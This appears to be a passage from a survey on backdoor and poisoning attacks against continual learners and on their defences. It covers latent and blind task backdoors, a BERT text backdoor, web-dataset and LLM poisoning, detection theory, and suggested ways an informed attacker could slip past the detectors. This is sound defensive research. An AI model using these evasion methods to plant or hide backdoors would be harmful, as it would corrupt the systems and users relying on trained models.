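Guo and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive by planting triggers in the first of five Split-CIFAR10 tasks and then training on four clean ones. They first tested three existing attacks. BadNets uses a fixed patch and wrong labels, a dynamic attack varies the patch from image to image, and a clean-label attack uses a faint pattern without changing any labels. All three worked on the first task and then lost much of their effect. When the model was trained using learning without forgetting, the attacks succeeded between 73% and 75% of the time on average over the five tasks, including the early ones, soon after the triggers were planted.

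A further test used generative replay and tracked a single picture of a dog that the attacker wanted the model to label "cat". Heat maps showed which parts of the picture most influenced the model. The strongest influence shifted from the trigger to the dog's face, and the label returned to "dog" at task 2 for the clean-label attack, task 3 for BadNets and task 4 for the dynamic attack. This resembles the linear classifier in which the object comes to outweigh the trigger, but the heat maps do not show whether the network has lost its response to the trigger or only responds more strongly to the dog.

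Surprisingly, generative replay did not preserve the fixed patch, although the generator in Kang and colleagues' Split MNIST experiments reproduced a similar one. The results may differ because Split-CIFAR10 images are much harder to generate. Without an attack, the generative learner reached only 64% accuracy on Split-CIFAR10, compared with almost 100% on Split MNIST. If the generator blurs away the patch, the learner rehearses the old classes without the trigger.

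### The latent backdoor

Guo and colleagues mainly propose placing the backdoor where later training will not disturb it. In their experiments, the parameters as a whole changed considerably between tasks, but some neurons stayed almost constant. They trained a ResNet-18 on Split-CIFAR10 with A-GEM, a replay method that also constrains updates using its stored examples. After the first task, they selected 200 neurons that were important to it and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. The appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

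The Latent Task Backdoor exploits this difference. The attacker controls the data, loss and resulting parameters of one task but cannot observe how later tasks will change the network. To estimate which neurons will stay stable, the attacker measures their importance to the current task, using the same diagonal Fisher values as EWC. The attacker then trains the most important neurons to respond to the trigger, while keeping the loss on clean images low enough that the model still appears to work.

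The best evidence for this account comes from planting the same backdoor in either the stable neurons or random ones. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the stable neurons, but rose sharply from the second task on when it was in random neurons. The experiment was repeated with twenty random seeds.

A-GEM does not penalize changes to important parameters, so EWC-style protection cannot explain why these neurons stayed stable. Guo and colleagues found that different tasks relied on largely separate sets of neurons, which overlapped by at most 6.4%. Later training may therefore leave the backdoor intact because the new tasks make little use of the neurons that carry it. If so, preventing forgetting would matter less to the attacker than choosing a part of the network that future training rarely changes.

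### The blind backdoor

The Blind Task Backdoor works through altered loss code that the victim runs. For each batch, the code makes triggered copies $x^+$ of some images, gives them the attacker's label $y^+$, and adds their loss to the ordinary one:

$$L_{blind} = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, L(\theta, x^+, y^+)$$

The weight $\beta$ compensates for the small number of triggered images. A further constraint keeps the combined loss on each earlier task from rising by more than a small tolerance. Calculating that loss requires examples from the earlier task, which regularisation methods do not keep, and the paper does not explain where the code would get them.

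The altered code has white-box access that its author lacks, and it stays in place for every task. Because it is still protecting the backdoor, a high success rate after the last task does not show that the backdoor survived clean training, which only the latent attack tests.

### How well the two attacks last

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks on six methods, using two networks and three image datasets: Split MNIST, permuted MNIST and Split-CIFAR10. The attacker put a small black square on 5% of the first task's images. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on Split-CIFAR10. XdG is a regularisation method that activates a different set of neurons for each task.

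| Method | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Latent: success (%) | Latent: clean accuracy (%) | Blind: success (%) | Blind: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| EWC | 86 | 90 | 82 | 95 | 82 |
| XdG | 86 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 81 |
| Learning without forgetting | 88 | 90 | 83 | 95 | 84 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 89 | 63 | 94 | 59 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 88 |

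Across all 36 combinations of method, network and dataset, the latent attack succeeded between 82% and 95% of the time and the blind attack between 85% and 99%. On average, the latent attack lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and the blind attack by about 3. For replay methods with the smaller network, Guo and colleagues' tables also show a loss of about 4 points under the latent attack, although they report a slight gain there and call the attack's overall effect on clean accuracy negligible. The loss is easiest to notice on Split MNIST, where the latent attack lowered EWC's accuracy from 100% to 91% with the smaller network, a drop that an operator expecting nearly perfect results would probably investigate.

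The latent backdoor also worked with less regular triggers. When the patch's position and colours varied at random, success fell by 2 points for generative replay and 5 for learning without forgetting. In another test, the trigger was an orange ball in photographs the researchers took themselves. The model gave the attacker's label to 82% of these photographs with generative replay and 86% with learning without forgetting.

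The only test on text used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort newsgroup messages by topic. The attacker added a trigger, the name of a baseball player, to messages about hockey so that the model would label them as baseball. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks but fell to 85% by the last.

Even the latent backdoor fades, though slowly. When the attack started at different points in permuted MNIST, its success rate against EWC fell by up to 1.4 points per task on average. At that rate, a backdoor from the first task would lose about 13 points over the next nine. It might eventually disappear in a learner that trains on hundreds of tasks, but the longest sequence in these experiments had ten.

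Two defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, failed against the latent attack. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that determines the model's answer regardless of what else the image shows. It lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5% and clean accuracy by 2 points. I-BAU searches for small perturbations that activate a backdoor, then retrains the model to resist them. It lowered the success rate to 88% and clean accuracy by 4 points. Guo and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence beforehand and do not report results for the unadapted version. They also tested the defences only on learning without forgetting with Split-CIFAR10. Neither defence was designed for continual learners. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) proposes one that is, and tests it against the latent attack.

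### Backdoors from substitute data

An attacker can also plant a lasting backdoor without controlling the training or seeing the model. In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) attacked learners that keep a large pre-trained image model fixed and train a classifier and a pool of small vectors called prompts. For each image, the learner selects the prompts that match it best and feeds them into the model with the image. The method stores no old images, so it suits an operator who buys data from several suppliers but is not allowed to keep it. The attacker is one of those suppliers and provides the images for a single class.

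This attacker alters at most 25 images and leaves their labels correct. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects in 200 classes, 25 images are 0.1% of the training data. To design the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate learner on a public dataset and searches for a faint pattern that makes the surrogate assign images to the attacker's target class. The attacker alternates between improving the pattern and training the surrogate further, so that the pattern has to work on a learner that keeps changing.

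The public dataset can show different objects from the victim's data because the attack mainly affects which prompts the learner selects. In one experiment, triggered images consistently matched a prompt that clean images matched least. The attack succeeded almost every time on a dataset of bird species, whether the public images came from Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

The table shows success rates on ImageNet-R for four of the six tested learners. The attacker's class was always in the first task, so in the longest sequence 19 clean tasks followed the attack. Clean accuracy changed by at most about 1 point.

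| Success rate (%) | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

The new attack succeeds less often against CODA-Prompt. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to CODA-Prompt combining all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so prompts trained on clean data still affect how the learner classifies triggered images. Narcissus, an older clean-label attack, quickly lost its effect. Against L2P on the bird dataset, it succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the new attack.

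The fixed image model probably helps the backdoor last, because later tasks change only the prompts and the classifier. The attacker also makes the trigger three times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images, where it changes each pixel by at most 16/255. The stronger trigger would be much easier to see.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether they had planted a backdoor. A pattern optimised on a surrogate may fool any similar model, poisoned or not. Such a pattern is an adversarial example, and its survival is not evidence of what the learner remembers. When they optimised the trigger with the usual cross-entropy loss, it fooled unpoisoned learners between 34% and 97% of the time. The final version uses a loss that scores each class separately and never fooled them, so it is a genuine backdoor. Umer and Polikar's papers do not include this check, although their plain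 frame is much less likely than an optimised pattern to fool a clean model.

### Is white-box knowledge necessary?

The attacks differ in what the attacker must control, and also in how much clean training the backdoor then has to survive.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker sees | Clean tasks afterwards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar, 2022 | 1% of the last task's data, with wrong labels | Data of that task, and of the target task against generative replay | None | 98–100% on colour images |
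| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to 25 images of one class, with correct labels | Data of that class and a public dataset | 4 to 19 | 71–99.8% on ImageNet-R |
| Guo and colleagues, latent | The training of one task | That task's data and the parameters | 4 to 9 | 82–95% |
| Guo and colleagues, blind | The loss code for all tasks | Neither the data nor the model | None without the altered code | 85–99% |

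An attacker can plant a backdoor without white-box knowledge, since only the latent attack requires reading the parameters. Reading them may help a backdoor last, because the attacker can find neurons that later tasks are unlikely to change. BadNets, which only needs altered data, averaged 75% with learning without forgetting, compared with 90% for the latent attack. But the latent attacker also controls a whole training run, and so can change the model as well as read it, so this comparison doesn't show how much reading the parameters helps. None of these papers tests an attacker who can read the parameters but only alter data, which would be a better test.

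How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the learner. Expanding architectures can preserve it completely. *BadGCL* (2026) studies backdoors in learners that classify the nodes of graphs, such as products that customers buy together. In one learner, which keeps separate prompts and parameters for each task, a backdoor from the first task still worked 100% of the time after the last task, because later tasks never changed the part of the model that held it. However, such a backdoor can affect only inputs that pass through that part. In learners that share their parameters across tasks, older graph attacks either faded badly or greatly reduced clean accuracy.

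Preventing forgetting most clearly preserves a backdoor when tasks use separate parameters. The evidence is weaker for regularisation. Guo and colleagues measured smaller parameter changes with regularisation methods than with replay methods, but the latent attack did about equally well against both, averaging 90.6% and 90.7% with the smaller network. The attacker used more neurons against replay, which may have made up for the larger changes. A direct test would plant an ordinary trigger in the first task and vary EWC's $\lambda$, including zero. If EWC preserves backdoors, the trigger should last longer as $\lambda$ rises.

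### Removing a backdoor by making the model forget it

A defender who finds a backdoor wants the model to forget it and keep everything else it has learned. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats removing the backdoor as the third task in a continual learning sequence, after the clean task and the backdoor itself. Removal is complete if the backdoor no longer has any effect and the model does about as well on clean data as one that never had a backdoor.

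Zhu and colleagues derive that the removal task must be aligned with the backdoor task, so that learning it overwrites the backdoor, and orthogonal to the clean task, so that it leaves the clean task intact. In the linear classifier with weights $(2, 0, -5)$, clean images produce no gradient for the third weight, so training on them cannot remove the backdoor. Training on triggered images with their correct labels raises that weight. But a defender rarely knows the trigger, so they search for perturbations that resemble it and train the model to resist them.

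They also warn that a backdoor may remain in the model after its success rate has dropped. They took models that existing defences had supposedly cleaned and trained them briefly on data with a few poisoned examples. In most cases, the success rate rose above 80%, while the same training had much less effect on models that had never had a backdoor. The linear classifier shows how this can happen. After the first weight rises to 6, the trigger no longer works, but the third weight is still −5. An attacker can make the trigger work again by lowering the third weight to −7, but in a clean model they would have to lower it from 0.

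The triggers that faded in Guo and colleagues' experiments may have left similar traces, since they measured only whether the triggers still worked. If so, an attacker who supplies data for two tasks could plant a trigger in the first, let it fade, and restore it later with much less poisoned data. Guo and colleagues did not test this. A test could add a few triggered images to the last task and compare the result with that of a learner not previously trained on the trigger, which would show how much of the backdoor had survived.

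## Which poisoning attacks can be defended against?

A learner that withstands one attack may fail against another, so experiments alone cannot show which attacks no defence can stop. Hu and Duan study this question theoretically for regularisation-based learners such as EWC, using the zero-sum game introduced earlier. At every task, the defender sets the learner's stiffness and the attacker responds with the most harmful perturbation.

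The attacker tries to increase the model's excess risk across all tasks so far, while the defender tries to reduce it. Neither can calculate this risk because both have only the current task's data, so Hu and Duan approximate it using the curvature of the losses.

A defence succeeds here if it guarantees that the excess risk falls to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. As before, $M$ is the budget for each poisoned task. Noise, unlike a shift, averages out to zero.

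| Tasks poisoned | Budget $M$ | Kind of change | Can the defender guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Any | Shift | No |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows at least in proportion to $T$ | Noise | No |
| A fixed number | Any | Either | Yes |
| A fixed share, or even all | Grows more slowly than $T$ | Noise | Yes |

### Why a steady shift defeats the learner

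The impossibility proof uses a learner with one parameter, like the toy learner in earlier sections. Suppose the right value for every task is 1, but the attacker shifts the data of every task so that its optimum is 1.5. A learner that starts at 0 with stiffness $h = 1$ moves to 0.75, 1.125 and 1.31, and eventually settles at 1.5. If the stiffness at task $t$ is $h_t$ and the attacker's shift is $\Delta$, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

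$$e_T = \Delta + (e_0 - \Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{h_t}{1+h_t}$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the start. The product is the share of the starting point that remains in the final parameter. If it shrinks to zero, the learner converges to a value that is wrong by $\Delta$. The defender can keep the product above zero by making the learner very stiff, but then the learner would not lose its initial error on clean data either.

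The attack works because a stream of clean tasks whose true optimum is 1.5 would produce exactly the same data. A learner that gives the right answer for that stream must give the wrong answer for the poisoned one. In Hu and Duan's terms, the malicious change is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change of task. This reasoning does not depend on regularisation, and a learner that stored every past example would do no better, because the attacker shifted all of them too. The defender would need information from outside the stream, such as a few examples from a trusted source.

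Noise is less harmful because it averages out over many tasks. If the attacker adds independent noise of variance $M$ to each task, averaging over $T$ tasks leaves a variance of at least $M/T$. This minimum is 0.01 for 100 tasks with a variance of 1, and also for 10,000 tasks with a variance of 100. An attacker who can increase the variance in proportion to the number of tasks therefore removes the benefit of learning from more tasks.

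The theorem is about reaching zero error, so it does not mean that every frequent attack does serious damage. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, although poisoning one task in ten would also count as frequent. If the attacker shifts only a tenth of the tasks by 0.5, a learner that weights all tasks equally ends up 0.05 from the right value. The learner has failed to converge to the right value, but an operator might find that error acceptable.

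### Finding a few poisoned tasks

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the defender can discard them so that they don't change the learner's parameters. But poisoned tasks are hard to identify, because an unusually large update can also come from a clean task that repairs earlier damage.

Suppose $h = 1$, clean tasks have their optimum at 0, and poisoned tasks have theirs at 4. A clean learner at 0 that trains on a poisoned task moves to 2. A learner that earlier attacks have moved to 4 also moves to 2 when it trains on a clean task. Both updates have size 2. Discarding such an update protects the clean learner but leaves the corrupted one at 4.

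Hu and Duan resolve this ambiguity by combining the last two updates so that the model's earlier position cancels. For the toy learner with constant stiffness, their detection score reduces to

$$d_t = \left|(1+h)(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}) - h(\theta_{t-1} - \theta_{t-2})\right| = |c_t - c_{t-1}|$$

where $c_t$ is the optimum for task $t$'s data. The score is thus the distance between the optima of two successive tasks, whatever happened before them. A corrupted learner at 4 that trains on two clean tasks makes updates of $-2$ and $-1$, and its score is $|-2 + 2| = 0$. A clean learner that trains on a clean task and then a poisoned one makes updates of 0 and 2, and its score is 4. With many parameters, matrices built from the curvature and the stiffness replace the factors $1+h$ and $h$, and the score covers only directions about which both tasks carry information.

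A high score does not show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the algorithm discards both updates and restores the model it had before them. Catching one poisoned task therefore usually means losing the update from a clean task as well.

The guarantee depends on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. Clean tasks also differ by chance, and with more tasks it becomes more likely that one pair will differ a lot. To keep the probability of any false alarm below $q$, the threshold has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T/q}$. An attacker can therefore shift a task by about that much without raising an alarm. But the learner gives each of the $T$ tasks roughly equal weight, so one such shift moves the final parameters by only about $1/\sqrt{qT}$. If $K$ poisoned tasks all push in the same direction, the squared error they cause is of order

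$$\frac{K^2}{qT}$$

With 10 poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000. If the attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, $K^2/T$ equals $T/100$ and grows without limit, so the guarantee no longer holds. When extreme noise values are rare enough, the defender can use a much lower threshold, and the guarantee extends to attacks in which the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than $T$.

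This guarantee may have a gap that an attacker who knows the algorithm could try to exploit by poisoning consecutive tasks. The score compares neighbouring tasks, so two poisoned neighbours with the same shift look normal. Suppose an attacker shifts three tasks in a row by the same amount. The first raises an alarm, and the algorithm discards it together with the clean task before it. The second then raises no alarm because the algorithm has no earlier update to compare it with, and the third raises none because it matches the second. The next clean task raises another alarm, but the algorithm only goes back to the model that already includes the second poisoned task. The proof bounds what each poisoned task contributes to the score but does not cover contributions that cancel.

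### Limiting the effect of constant noise

If the attacker adds noise to every task, discarding suspicious tasks would leave the learner with nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead make the learner less sensitive to the noise that would harm it most.

Suppose a linear model is trained on examples that each have a single nonzero feature $x$, and it fits each example's label by adjusting that feature's weight. If $x$ is 1, adding 0.1 to the label moves the weight by 0.1. If $x$ is 0.2, the same change to the label moves the weight by 0.5, because a smaller feature needs a larger change in weight to produce the same change in output. An attacker with a limited budget would therefore put all the noise on examples with the smaller feature.

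With a stiffness of $\lambda$ on a feature's weight, changing the label by 0.1 moves the weight by $0.1 \times x/(x^2 + \lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.16 for the small feature reduces its weight's movement from 0.5 to 0.1, the same as for the large feature, so the attacker no longer gains by choosing between them. However, the small feature's weight then moves only a fifth of the way towards each task's optimum, even when the task is clean.

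In the general solution, the stiffness in each of the most sensitive directions is

$$\lambda_j = A\sqrt{\gamma_j} - \gamma_j$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $j$ ($x^2$ in the example), and the number of examples is set to 1 for simplicity. The factor $A$, which is 1 in the example, rises with the attacker's budget. In less sensitive directions, the defender uses the stiffness that suits ordinary noise. The defender must therefore know the budget or an upper limit for it, and an estimate that is too high slows learning on every task.

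EWC also converges under this kind of attack, so the defence changes only the speed of convergence. The attack causes an error in EWC of about $M/(T\gamma_{min})$, where $\gamma_{min}$ is the curvature in the weakest direction. In the example, that is $25M/T$. The new defence replaces $\gamma_{min}$ with the square of an average of $\sqrt{\gamma_j}$ over the protected directions, weighted by each direction's share of the remaining error. If the error is split equally between the two directions, it is about $2.8M/T$, ignoring ordinary noise. If nearly all the error is in the weaker direction, the advantage disappears. Hu and Duan prove the comparison only for a special case where the protected directions stay the same over time.

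### What the proofs assume

Both guarantees apply to linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels. They also assume that one set of parameters is right for every task, which makes detection much easier. In class-incremental learning, a task with new classes would have a different optimum, so the score could be high even without an attack. The analysis of constant noise also assumes that the data of all tasks vary along the same main directions.

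Hu and Duan argue that the linear case is informative because very large networks behave almost linearly near their starting parameters, and because many current methods train only a linear layer on top of a fixed pre-trained model. Even in the linear case, storage is a practical obstacle because the detection algorithm keeps about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters, or roughly 18 billion for a linear classifier with 768 inputs and 100 outputs. Keeping only the diagonals of the matrices reduces this to a multiple of $p$ but makes the score approximate.

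### Testing the theory on images

For their main experiments, Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and divided them into 100 tasks of 500 images. A fixed pre-trained model turned each image into 768 features, and the learner trained a linear classifier on them. Hu and Duan also trained a small convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-10, divided in the same way. Because the division is random, every task contains the same mix of classes. The experiments therefore satisfy the assumption that clean tasks resemble one another and do not show how new classes would affect the score.

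When the attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks, the detection score peaked at each poisoned task, and the algorithm found all 10 on both datasets. With the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, while plain EWC and iCaRL improved more slowly. The CIFAR-100 attack had little visible effect on accuracy, so an operator without the detection score might have missed it.

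However, the attack on CIFAR-100 was crude, adding 10 to every feature of every training example in the poisoned tasks. An attacker who supplies images cannot set the features directly, and a defender who compared the average features of successive tasks would probably notice such a large shift without a special score. The attack also changed features rather than labels, so it falls outside the case the theorem covers. With 10 poisoned tasks in 100, $K^2/T$ is 1, so the theory guarantees little for a sequence of this length.

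The alarm rule in the CIFAR-10 experiment is simpler than the theoretical threshold. It flags a task if the score is more than 2.5 times the average of the last five scores, so an attacker could avoid detection by increasing the poisoning gradually. If clean tasks score about 1, a poisoned task that scores 2.4 is not flagged. The clean task after it also scores 2.4, because it differs from the poisoned task by just as much, and is not flagged either. These two scores raise the average to 1.56 and the limit to 3.9, so the next task can be poisoned considerably more without being flagged. Hu and Duan did not test such an attack, and since they chose the poisoned tasks at random, the chance of three in a row was only about 7%.

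In the experiment with constant noise, the attacker could poison every CIFAR-100 task with a budget of 2,000, and it calculated the noise by solving its side of the game. The defence improved accuracy more quickly than EWC or iCaRL did. The budget was far smaller than in the other experiment, where adding 10 to 768 features of 500 examples gives a squared size of 38.4 million. A budget of 2,000 allows an average change of only about 0.07 per feature. In the theory, budgets are classified by how they grow as the task sequence gets longer, and experiments at a single length cannot test that classification.

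### Stored examples as protection

The ranking of the undefended learners depended on how many tasks the attacker poisoned. iCaRL did better than EWC when the attacker shifted 10 tasks, but significantly worse when the attacker added noise to all tasks. The version of iCaRL in these experiments kept five examples per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10, and trained on them together with the new data, with no penalty for changing the parameters.

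Hu and Duan explain that clean stored examples kept iCaRL from drifting in the attacker's direction when attacks were rare. They attribute its poor performance under constant noise to the missing penalty, which left it more sensitive to the attack. The memory may also contribute. If it draws equally on all tasks, about 90% of its examples are clean when the attacker poisons a tenth of the tasks, but none are when the attacker poisons every task. Poisoning every task while keeping the memory clean would show which explanation matters more.

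In the blurring attack from the section on plasticity, a clean memory protected the other tasks but not the one that was attacked. Pawlak and colleagues blurred all the images in one CIFAR-10 task, and final accuracy on that task fell from 74.8% to 0.0% even with 2,000 stored examples.

Stored examples help mainly against an attacker who poisons only a few tasks to damage others. They do not stop the learner from training on poisoned data, and once those data enter the memory, the learner rehearses them too.

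### Rolling back a suspicious task

Pawlak and colleagues found only two earlier defences against poisoning in continual learning, and both address backdoors. One is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The other, Umer and Polikar's *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), addresses an attacker who can access the data of tasks that come after the target task.

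Pawlak and colleagues' weaker attacker, who sees only one task's data, can still evade an obvious check, validation on held-out images. Operators usually take these images from the new task itself, so if the attacker has blurred the task, the validation images are blurred too, and the model does well on them.

Their defence saves the model before each task, trains on the task, and returns to the saved version if a detector finds signs of poisoning. The detector passes the task's images through the old and new models and measures how far the average activations in each layer have moved. It keeps a running total of these distances across the layers. The total rises more steeply after training on poisoned data, so the detector raises an alarm if the slope exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold by training several times on one early task known to be clean. This trusted task provides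 the kind of outside information that a defender lacks in Hu and Duan's impossibility proof.

The detector was tested on tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes. With the threshold set to the highest slope from the clean task, it caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred only half the classes. The attack that blurs half the classes is therefore harder to detect, and it also does more harm to later tasks. Lowering the threshold slightly, to the 90th percentile of the clean slopes, raised the detection rates to 85% and 70%, with false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks.

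These rates are rough. The paper describes a test set with 8% poisoned tasks, but its results are consistent with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, so each poisoned task accounts for 5 percentage points. The attacks also were not designed to avoid the detector. An attacker could, for example, use a weaker blur, but that would also reduce the damage. The experiments do not show how much damage an attacker could do while staying below the threshold.

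Rolling back does more harm in class-incremental learning than in Hu and Duan's experiments, where every task contains the same classes and skipping a few tasks loses little. A class-incremental learner that skips a task does not learn its classes at all. An attacker who wants to prevent it from learning those classes succeeds whether or not the detector raises an alarm, unless the operator can obtain clean data for them.

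### Cleaning the data within each task

If the attacker can alter only a small part of each task, the defender can remove the suspicious examples and keep the rest. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, by Lin, Ye and colleagues, takes this approach against an attacker who poisons 5% of every task by adding a trigger to images and changing their labels to a target class.

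The learner uses a fixed pre-trained image model and adds a small new network, called an expert, for each task. Before training an expert, the defence divides the images of each class into two clusters by their features. Images that share a trigger should resemble one another more than ordinary images of the class do, so the defence sets the tighter cluster aside as suspicious. It keeps the whole class if the clusters are similar in size, unless the class is unusually large. It also sets aside images whose labels do not belong to the current task.

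The expert first trains on the images that remain. The defence then relabels each suspicious image with the most confident expert's prediction, and keeps it only if the resulting training gradient resembles that of a typical example of that class. At test time, the system uses the expert whose stored class averages are closest to the input's features.

Lin and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets against BadNets, the latent backdoor of Guo and colleagues, and CBACL, a backdoor attack designed for continual learning. No attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs was between 90.9% and 92.2% on poisoned CIFAR-100 and 93.2% without poison. These are results from one run each, but a second test with three random seeds allows a fairer check of what the parts contribute:

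| CIFAR-100 under BadNets | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 91.2 | 0.08 |
| Without recovering suspicious images | 91.4 | 0.14 |
| Without cleaning the data | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| Without separate experts | 35.0 | 0.10 |

Cleaning the data removed the backdoor, and the separate experts prevented forgetting. Recovering suspicious images made no clear difference here, but it raised clean accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7% in another test that added the components one at a time. That test still chose experts by their confidence when recovery was added, which may explain the larger effect.

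The comparison with other learners is less informative. The other learners trained for one pass through each task's data, while the new method made six. Some of the attacks were also much weaker than in their original experiments, and a success rate near zero is less impressive if the attack often fails without a defence. The latent backdoor succeeded 93% of the time against A-GEM in Guo and colleagues' tests on Split-CIFAR10, but only 20.1% of the time against A-GEM here. This is probably because all the learners now used a fixed pre-trained model, which left the attacker fewer neurons in which to place the backdoor.

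These results are compatible with Hu and Duan's theorem, even though the attacker poisons every task and changes the data in a consistent way. The theorem assumes that the attacker shifts all the data in a task, whereas here 95% of the images are clean, so the poisoned ones stand out from the rest. Whether a defence is possible therefore depends on how much of each task the attacker controls, as well as on how often the attacker strikes.

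### Does the defence work against an attacker who knows it?

As with evasion, an attack adapted to the defence is a harder test than one designed for undefended learners. The four defences differ in how extensively they were tested against adapted attacks.

| Defence | Attacker it assumes | Main result | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing successive updates | Reads the model, poisons a few tasks | Found all 10 poisoned tasks among 100 | Not in the experiments |
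| Extra stiffness in sensitive directions | Reads the model, adds limited noise to any task | Converged faster than EWC and iCaRL | Yes, the attacker responds to the stiffness |
| Rolling back suspicious tasks | Has one task's data, cannot read the model | Found 60–85% of poisoned tasks | No |
| Cleaning data and adding experts | Poisons 5% of every task | Attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time | Not in the main comparison |

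The extra stiffness is the only defence designed from the start for an informed attacker, because in the game the attacker chooses the noise after the defender has chosen the stiffness. It is also the narrowest defence, since the game allows the attacker to add noise but not to shift the data.

Even an attacker who cannot read the trained learner may find the data-cleaning defence easy to study. The defence clusters images using features from a pre-trained model whose parameters are public, so the attacker can calculate the same features and predict which images it will set aside. The supporting theorem assumes that clean and poisoned images are well separated in these features, but such an attacker would try to prevent that separation.

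The attacker could also exploit the rule that the tighter cluster is suspicious. Varying the trigger from image to image might spread the poisoned images more widely than the clean ones. The defence would then treat the clean images as suspicious and train the expert first on the poisoned cluster. Later tasks would not erase a backdoor that entered an expert this way, because the learner freezes each expert once its task is over.

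## How realistic is this much access?

BrainWash and PACOL assume an attacker who can read the model's parameters just before a task begins and can also alter that task's data. Reading parameters and altering training data require separate permissions, and in many real systems different people hold them. An attacker with only one may still do harm, but usually needs a different attack.

### Reading the parameters

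If a company downloads a model with published parameters and trains it further on private data, an attacker can download the same parameters and know exactly where the first update starts. The attacker's copy is out of date after that update, so attacks that need the current parameters are more realistic on the company's first task than on later ones.

A phone's owner may be able to recover a model stored on the phone, as in the reverse-engineering example from Papernot and colleagues. If the vendor trains the model centrally and sends every new version to all phones, the owner can obtain a snapshot of each one. But the owner doesn't usually supply the vendor's next batch of training data. Federated learning is an exception because each device receives the shared model and returns an update computed on its own data. A malicious participant can read the current parameters and influence the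 next ones, though only through its own share of the update.

Kluss and Bunzel suggest that an attacker who cannot get the parameters may try to approximate them by querying the model. They do not test how accurate the copy would have to be, and the attacker would have to update it after every task. Insiders can get access more easily. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, someone inside an organisation may have its intrusion detection model, while an eavesdropper sees only the network traffic.

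### Buying and editing training data

Altering training data can be cheap, even for an outsider. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Users download the images from the original sites, but some of those sites' domain names have expired. An attacker who buys one of these domains can serve any image, with the original caption, to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

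"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is roughly 41,000 images, and an attacker may need far fewer. In a local simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images from domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, then trained an image model on the altered dataset. The model gave a picture they had chosen the wrong label they intended 60% of the time.

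Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already poisoned a dataset this way. They searched two datasets for images that had changed after the domains hosting them got new owners, and found only a domain reseller showing advertisements. They knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

Their other attack is closer to poisoning a continual learner, because the data arrive in batches on a known schedule. Many language datasets use copies of Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of the English edition twice a month. The snapshot process visits articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this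 way, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

The continual learning attacks PACOL and BrainWash poison a far larger share of the data than the 0.01% that an attacker can poison for 60 dollars, but they keep each change small. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to hide their changes this way. A threat model for web data should therefore often allow fewer poisoned examples but larger changes to each.

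### Users, contractors and suppliers

A model that learns from its users gives each of them some write access. Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016 that attacks that used this access were common against spam filters and intrusion detectors. The best-known incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned from its users. None of these attacks needed white-box access, since anyone can send a spam filter an email or a chatbot a message.

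Contractors who write or label examples may control a larger share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about poisoning web data. A supplier could also provide all the data for one task, which would give it the write access that BrainWash requires.

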